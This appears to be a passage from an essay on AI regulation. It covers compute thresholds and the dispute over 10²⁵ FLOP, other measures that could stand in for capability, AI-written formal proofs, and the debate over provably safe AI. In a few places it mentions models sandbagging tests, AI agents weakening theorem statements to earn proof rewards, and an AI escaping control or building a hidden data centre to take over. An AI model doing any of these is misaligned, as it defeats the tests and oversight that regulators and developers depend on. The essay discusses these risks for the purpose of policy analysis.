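Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C operations today, and that better algorithms halve this amount every h months. The capability drops below a fixed line L after

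h × log₂(C ÷ L) months.

The halving time is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues say that measuring algorithmic efficiency at the scale of frontier models is prohibitively expensive, and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. Nesov guesses that new methods available in 2026 made pretraining, the main stage of training, about three times as efficient. If a gain of that size takes a year, the compute needed halves about every eight months. Since this is one person's guess, the table also includes progress at twice and half that rate.

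The starting points are also uncertain. Nesov considers a case where Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. People in the political debate have also cited a figure of about 10²⁷ for leading models.

| Operations needed today | Line | Halving every 4 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 6 months | 13 months | 25 months |
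| 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 20 months | 39 months | 79 months |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 13 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 27 months | 53 months | 106 months |

Under the middle estimate, a capability that needs 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would fall below California's threshold in about a year. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would add a little over two years. This could happen sooner if progress speeds up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, as McCandlish expects. Most developers could take longer because they may not learn the best methods for some time.

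Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ after two years to keep covering the same capability. It would have to rise to keep covering only the largest few training runs. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the threshold would reach between 1.6 × 10²⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years, more than 100 times the lower threshold. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier", which suggests a rising threshold, but the legislature's worry about catastrophic risk suggests a falling one.

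The falling threshold would also cover old models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations several years ago may be far weaker than a new one trained with the same amount. Erben and colleagues say a regulator might have to add a condition about when the developer built the model, which would complicate the rule.

### The dispute over 10²⁵

Anthropic supported SB 53 with the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers, and it used the same figure in a draft federal bill. Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the draft leaked in October and caused a backlash that put the company on the defensive.

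David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration and a prominent critic of the bill, said in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, the proposed threshold is about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. Sacks argued on 30 November that big companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect the companies it was supposed to restrain.

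He has a point about cost. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that computation gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year. If 10²⁵ FLOP cost $7 million in 2024, it would cost about $4 million in 2026, which many start-ups could afford. The number of models that would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP as a result is very uncertain. The 2025 study's forecasts for dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

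But the hundredfold gap is misleading for at least one leading company. Four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models were below 10²⁶, so any of them above 10²⁵ exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. McCandlish also said that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A revenue test like California's could protect start-ups while keeping the lower threshold for large companies. Sacks's objection would then apply mainly to start-ups that grow.

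A lower threshold is also harder to verify. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 H100s, a verifier had to account for all but about 6 per cent of a year's computation to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have to account for all but about 0.6 per cent. The speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 or 2 per cent with the time of day, which is more than that margin.

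This matters most for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN argues that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the designers of such agreements assumed. Nesov replies that the timing depends on which capabilities are dangerous. If a model like Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival three times as efficient would still need 10²⁶ to match it, and more to match its successors.

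### Other stand-ins

Measures other than compute could also stand in for capability. They differ in how easily a developer can prove them, when they can be measured, and how closely they track what a model can do.

| Stand-in | Can a developer prove it? | When is it known? | How well does it track capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes for a declared run, once the parties agree on what counts | Before training | Fairly well on average, but less well each year for a fixed line |
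| Parameter count | Yes, exactly | Before training | Poorly |
| Spending or revenue | An auditor can check it, but not prove it mathematically | Before training | Poorly for a single model |
| Pretraining loss | Yes, on a fixed text | After pretraining | Well for the raw model, but it misses later training |
| Test scores | Yes, on a fixed test | After training | Most directly, if the model is trying |

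Parameter count is the easiest to prove, but it leaves out how long the developer trained the model and on what data. The GSM8K results show how quickly a limit on parameters would go out of date.

Spending can mean the cost of one training run or the size of the company. A limit on training cost measures much the same thing as a compute limit, but regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and a fixed sum buys more computation every year. Company size is easier to check because auditors already examine accounts. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure, lists criteria such as a valuation above $10 billion, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 AI employees, alongside the 10²⁶ compute threshold. These criteria identify companies that can afford to comply, but they don't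 distinguish a company's dangerous models from its harmless ones, and they would miss a small team that fine-tunes a powerful open model.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's own figures. Loss reflects better algorithms, so a loss limit doesn't go out of date as a compute limit does. A developer could also prove its model's loss with the methods for fixed inputs, provided it had not trained the model on the test text. But Kaplan sees drawbacks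 in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

Direct tests of capability come closest to measuring what regulators want to know. Cryptographic proofs can fix one of the problems Erben and colleagues mention, which is that a company might test one model and deploy another, but they can't fix the others. Scores depend heavily on how the tester words the questions, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A regulator would then learn very little from a valid proof of a low score. Tests also come too late to help regulators decide which training runs to watch.

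One way around this is to use compute to choose which models to test, then base any restrictions on the results. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that works roughly this way. Under the bill, independent evaluators would periodically examine frontier models and the companies that build them. If they found that a model could cause at least $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then have to bring the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to block the model's release.

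Under this arrangement, a harmless model above the line would need an evaluation, but the government would not block it merely for its size. A dangerous model below the line would still go unevaluated.

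## What remains hard when proofs become cheap

Proofs about software used to take experts years to write, which was a good reason for regulators not to ask for them. That reason became much weaker in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote machine-checked proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company.

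The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs with fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds automatically generated inputs to one part of a library and records any crash. Anthropic turned the expected outcomes of existing tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 tests that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A typical memory error is writing past the end of an array, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check that programmers put in the code, for example that a length is never negative.

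The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never cover them all. Looking for proofs also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The theorems are about a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V chip with a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that a library gives the right answers, so an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would pass. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so 123 is the number of successes, not a success rate.

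### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates the programs running on it from one another. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* that Anthropic's project took a few weeks and produced about 180 million lines of proof. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or 33 lines per instruction.

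Nobody has to read all 180 million lines, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, since a model's mistakes do no damage and it can try again.

The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input, which is a much stronger result than the absence of crashes. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026) completed a further proof that, on 64-bit Arm processors and under a published list of assumptions, the kernel stops an application from learning information without authorisation. For each of these results, experts had to write a separate specification of what a kernel should do.

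The 123 libraries needed almost no new specification. "No memory error" can be stated in one sentence and means the same thing for an image decoder as for an XML parser. Only the assertions differ between libraries, and programmers had already written those. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, conforms to a published standard, RFC 1950, but most programs have no such standard.

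### What each specification has to define

If an AI system can write the proof, the remaining work depends mostly on the claim. Here are the claims from earlier sections beside the one Claude proved.

| Claim | What the specification must define | What it must model outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| The program never makes a memory error | The chip's instructions and the memory that the program may use | How the operating system responds to requests |
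| This training run takes under 10²⁶ FLOP | What counts as one operation, and which computations belong to the run | Nothing |
| This file is in the approved dataset | The hash function, the file format and the approved root | Nothing |
| For every input in this range, the output stays in that range | The network's arithmetic and the two ranges | Nothing, unless the numbers stand for something physical |
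| This system causes no harm | Harm, the people it could affect, the period, and what would have happened otherwise | Everyone and everything that the system could affect |

The outside world starts to matter when a proof relates a network's inputs to its outputs, because the inputs may be wrong. In the ACAS Xu proofs, the inputs are five numbers, including the distance to another aircraft. If a faulty sensor reports 5,000 feet when the true distance is 1,500, the network may give the wrong advice without violating any property that the solver proved. To prove that two aircraft never collide, someone would also have to model the sensors, the aircraft and the other pilot.

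Harm is hard to specify even when everything involved is software. In an online discussion of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, one critic imagined an old database server on the internet with an undiscovered bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. A proof that a new program will never send those requests would need a specification that includes the code of every system the program might contact. A programmer could instead prove that the program contacts nothing, but such a program would be useless for most purposes. The critic pointed out that proving a program secure against attack is much easier, because that claim concerns only the program's own behaviour.

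### True theorems about the wrong thing

Even short specifications can contain errors. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) that their developers had proved correct. Some of the bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most were in the unverified code that connects the proven parts to the network and the disk, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. None was in the proven parts themselves. The proofs relied on false assumptions, for example that the network would never deliver the same message twice.

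A more recent case is SP1 Hypercube, a system for producing zero-knowledge proofs. Its developer, Succinct, announced in October 2025 that it had joined with another company to verify all of the system's core "chips", the circuits that represent a processor's instructions. Gunton (2026) explains in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system, but a customer who had read only the announcement could easily have assumed that it established more.

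AI makes specifications as well as proofs easier to write, but the specifications it writes can fail to describe the real program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) collect several examples in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the subject, but most of their evidence comes from other researchers. One group asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database, and got essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd is based on. It passed every automatic check but bore little resemblance to Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for matching the real program.

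A specification can also fail to express what its author meant. In one test, researchers gave AI systems a deliberately false statement to translate into the Lean language: "If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 5 × 3² = 45). One system's translation declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable. A compute limit could go wrong in a similar way. "If this run stops within a million steps, it takes under 10²⁶ FLOP" might be a true theorem, but it sets no limit for a script that runs longer.

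Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. Review by another AI system helps only partly. In one study they cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications. People therefore still have to read the definitions, which takes time. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that writing the definitions and theorem statements was harder than writing the proofs, and that staff spent most of their time making Claude's definitions readable enough to audit. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification and thinks AI has made it mainstream, but still doesn't feel much confidence when someone claims to have formally verified a system.

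Anthropic's project avoided many of these problems. Its theorems are about the compiled program, so Claude couldn't misread the source code, and the specifications came from tests that people were already using. The definition of the chip still had to be right, but the project used RISC-V, a fairly simple design with a public definition. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering a complete Linux program for x86, the much more complicated design in most servers. For AI workloads, someone would still have to supply the missing definition of Nvidia's machine code, which better proof writing would not provide.

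### The case for designing provable systems

Tegmark and Omohundro propose designing systems so that their safety can be proven, rather than verifying arbitrary existing software. In replies to critics in 2024, Omohundro said that this is why the halting problem doesn't matter. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026, and the October project suggests they were about right for ordinary software.

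Omohundro argued that people don't have to trust an AI system to benefit from its work. If the AI designs a program or a control system and supplies a proof, a small checker can confirm the proof, regardless of who built the AI. He proposed that power grids, laboratories and other infrastructure reject any instruction that comes without a proof. People wouldn't need to understand the large neural network, because only the simpler system it designed would be allowed to act.

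The limits can be simple. Anyone can buy a DNA synthesiser for a few thousand dollars, and Omohundro considers it insane that many of these machines will make whatever sequence the owner types in. He would build machines that make a sequence only if a governing body has signed it, and that erase their cryptographic keys if someone tampers with them. His version of the 2023 chip proposal works on the same principle.

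Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. That is still true; the largest network in the 2025 verification competition had 138 million parameters. He also doubts that explicit, provable programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If they can't, companies will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with their risks.

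Omohundro's design largely accepts the objection about size, because it doesn't require a proof about the large network. The objection about competition is harder to answer. A rule that every action needs a proof would be easy to follow in a DNA laboratory, where an hour's delay hardly matters, but much harder to apply to an AI assistant that answers emails.

### Models of the physical world

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argued in 2024 that nobody will get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and at best will get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He said that the most worrying threats, such as engineered viruses, are too complex to model, and that predicting them would also require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which nobody has. He expected AI to do little to improve models of the physical world until it was too late.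 The October project doesn't settle whether he was right about that, because Claude worked with models of a chip and an operating system, which people had designed to follow exact rules.

Omohundro replied that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that a proof doesn't have to predict everything. His example was a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, then without friction the total energy never changes:

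```
E = ½mv² + ½kx²
```

The first term can't be negative, so ½kx² is never more than E, and x is never more than √(2E ÷ k). With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point. The proof takes two lines and needs no simulation.

But the bound holds only if someone measures the starting energy and the stiffness correctly and nobody pushes the weight later. Another participant doubted that minds built from neural networks obey any law as neat as the conservation of energy. Omohundro agreed that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail but said he wanted to constrain them rather than predict them.

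Omohundro also pointed out that engineers build safe bridges by following precise rules, and that a program like Lean could check whether a design follows them. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro accepted that current rules probably wouldn't hold up against a powerful adversary and called for much stricter ones. That is a large concession, because the new rules would have to come from better models of materials and loads, not better proofs.

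In 2024 a container ship lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. One participant asked what anyone could have proven about the ship. Proving that it keeps its power is trivial on a circuit diagram, where power sources never fail, and impossible at the level of atoms. An engineer would have to choose a level of detail in between and list the failures to consider. That list might omit the real cause, and it would not include managers who cut corners or crews who ignore the manual. Omohundro answered that proofs can't prevent physical failures, but can limit how likely they are and how much damage they do.

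DNA synthesis is the clearest example of the two sides arguing about different proofs. Hatfield-Dodds understood the 2023 plan as requiring synthesis machines to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro's signature rule would require a proof only that the machine makes nothing but signed sequences, which needs no microbiology. A committee would decide which sequences to sign. If it approved a dangerous one by mistake, the machine would make it even though the proof was correct.

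### How much a specification can ask for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Tegmark, Omohundro and others, covers both kinds of claim. Its approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, with a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The paper ranks safety specifications on a scale from having none to encoding everything that people might want in every situation. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never happen.

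Hatfield-Dodds turned down an offer to co-author the paper. He supports the research as one approach among several, but he thinks this arrangement only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. A supporter replied that the paper allows for other possible routes to a guarantee.

They did find one question that an experiment could answer. Omohundro and a colleague had suggested designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would manage it by the end of 2026, and a co-author of the paper accepted the idea. A lock is a small object that obeys well-understood physics, but the proof would need a definition of picking, which would have to settle whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure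 sensors and adjustable teeth, counts. Omohundro said that anyone making such a claim has to specify the class of attackers, and suggested keeping the part that reads the key separate from the part that checks it. Months later the co-author put his chances below 10 per cent because no suitable project had started.

### What is left of the disagreement

Much of the dispute disappears once both sides use "prove" in its formal sense. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark mainly want mundane guarantees, such as software without security holes and hardware that resists tampering. He doesn't expect proofs to identify harmful DNA or detect bad thoughts in a huge transformer any time soon. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software. But the critics had some reason to expect more ambitious claims, because the 2023 paper's examples include a guarantee that an AI system never invents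 a bioweapon.

The remaining disagreement is about how much protection the mundane guarantees would give, which mathematics can't settle. Omohundro thinks most attacks by advanced AI would exploit insecure computers, weak cryptography and poorly controlled machines, so proofs about those would remove much of the danger. His critics expect serious harm to come through routes nobody has modelled, including persuasion, biology and human carelessness. The evidence from software supports Omohundro's view that the proofs are feasible, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much harm they would prevent.

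Both sides also recognise that provable infrastructure protects people only where it is installed. One critic said that an AI system trying to take over, or a person controlling one, could build a hidden data centre and ignore everyone else's rules. Omohundro called this problem potentially huge. His long-term plan requires all AI systems to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is highest in the years before that exists.
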